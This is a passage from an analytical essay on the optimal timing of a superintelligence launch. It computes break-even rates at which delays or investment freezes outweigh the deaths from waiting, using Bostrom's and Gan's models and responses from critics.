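where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The blog version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results in full. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people should launch at once when it starts at 5 percent, wait 8 months when it starts at 20 percent, and wait more than 9 years when it starts at 50 percent. If safety work halves the risk every year, they should wait 7 months even when it starts at 5 percent.

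The same equations give a break-even for a short delay. Waiting is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk of the launch by at least

m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

With Bostrom's figures and a starting risk of 5 percent, that is 2.5 × 0.95 − 0.07, or about 2.3 percentage points a year. This is more than 50 times even the high-case break-even for the output lost from a one-year investment freeze.

But 2.3 points is too high for a delay of one or two years. Bostrom gets his death rate of 2.5 percent a year by dividing one by 40, the number of years the average person has left. Most people are young, however, and far fewer than 1 in 40 will die next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the break-even falls to about 0.65 points for each year of delay.

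The correction could determine whether a freeze is worth its cost. A two-year investment freeze would delay the end of the AI takeoff by about 12 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, that delay would lower a 5 percent risk by 1.6 percentage points. That reduction is well above 0.65 points but below the 2.3 points that Bostrom's death rate implies.

Even 0.65 points assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish death soon after its launch. If AI medicine prevented only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, and the break-even would be at most about 0.08 points. It would be lower if most of those people were old and would have gained only a few years each. The 0.08-point figure is still several times the break-even for a 2 percent loss of GDP, so medical progress matters even on modest assumptions. Jones similarly finds that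 people who would refuse a large risk of extinction in return for greater wealth may accept it in return for lower mortality.

### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about future generations. He also doubts that living people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom does not discuss.

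A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tests the same assumption with a case in which everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. The critic argues that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, though it would not be one if only the welfare of existing people counted. Another participant replies that people care little about the distant future in practice, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom answers that he was working out what follows from one moral view, and that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones.

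The infertility case is a persuasive reason not to use Bostrom's model alone, but someone who cares about both present and future people should still count the deaths during a delay, while also giving survival extra weight. Including Jones's single future generation, for example, would lower the 0.65-point figure, but by less than two-thirds, because Bostrom's long-lived survivors already have so much to lose.

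*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a delay can be worth the lives lost by waiting. It would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments are consistent with the break-even of 0.65 points a year. But the essay argues that delay would hardly lower the risk, because cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer through use and not through pauses. This argument is strong for failures that people survive and can learn from, but much weaker for a failure that kills everyone the first time.

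Bostrom also has a more detailed model that favors some pauses. It assumes that safety research is slow until companies have a system capable of superintelligence to study, and very fast for a few months afterwards. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it. Gan's model mostly favors earlier pauses. They differ largely because Bostrom assumes the danger begins at release, which makes waiting beforehand safe, whereas Gan assumes a very capable model is already dangerous while its developers are studying it. A late pause could therefore be deadly if Gan is right, but if Bostrom is right, a freeze today would use up people's patience before a pause is most useful.

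### When a freeze might raise the risk

The break-even rule needs the expected fall in risk, which averages over the chance that a freeze makes matters worse. If q is the probability that it helps, then

expected fall = q × (fall if it helps) − (1 − q) × (rise if it does harm)

For example, in the estimates based on Gan's equations, a two-year investment freeze lowers a starting risk of 5 percent by 1.6 percentage points if safety research is productive and raises it by 2.5 points if that research is useless. A one-year freeze lowers it by 1.4 points or raises it by 0.9. The table assumes these are the only two possibilities and shows how likely productive safety research has to be for the freeze to be worthwhile. The second row uses the high case for lost output.

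| Costs included | One-year freeze | Two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe only | 39% | 61% |
| Lost output as well | 41% | 63% |
| Lost output and 0.65 points for each year that superintelligence is late | 57% | 79% |

The lost output changes the required probability by only two percentage points. Someone who is 50 percent confident that safety research will be productive should reject the two-year freeze even if it is free. They should accept the one-year freeze at its full economic cost, unless superintelligence would end aging.

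Bostrom lists recession among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, because people who expect to get poorer may see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth, which would make it harder for countries to agree on AI. He also warns that a short moratorium could become permanent. In his simplest model, a permanent ban would deprive people alive today of nearly all of their expected 1,400 years of life, so a 5 percent chance of one would be almost as bad as a 5 percent risk of extinction. If superintelligence would bring only faster growth, the chance of a permanent ban would matter far less.

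### Whether the same money would buy more safety

Even if a freeze passes the break-even test, a cheaper measure might reduce the risk as much. A loss of 2 percent of GDP is about $680 billion. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computing power, that sum would pay for 680,000 researchers for a year. Far fewer people have the skills, so governments could not usefully spend that much on safety research. But a $10 billion program would cost about $30 per American, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.0002 percentage points.

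Using existing chips differently may be the closest alternative. In one of Gan's examples, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research for seven and a half months. It then develops its models at the usual speed, which takes a smaller share of its chips because it has added many more by then. Customers get no services during the first stage, but over five years they lose only 4.1 percent of the services' value. The plan depends on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes, as does the investment freeze in the table above.

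Cheaper measures also reduce how much risk a freeze can remove. If other policies cut a 5 percent risk to 3 percent, and a freeze removed a third of the remaining risk, the freeze would lower the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 1.7. That is still far above the break-even for lost output. If the other policies cut the risk to 0.2 percent, the same freeze would lower it by 0.07 percentage points, which would justify a two-year investment freeze in the low case but not in the high case.
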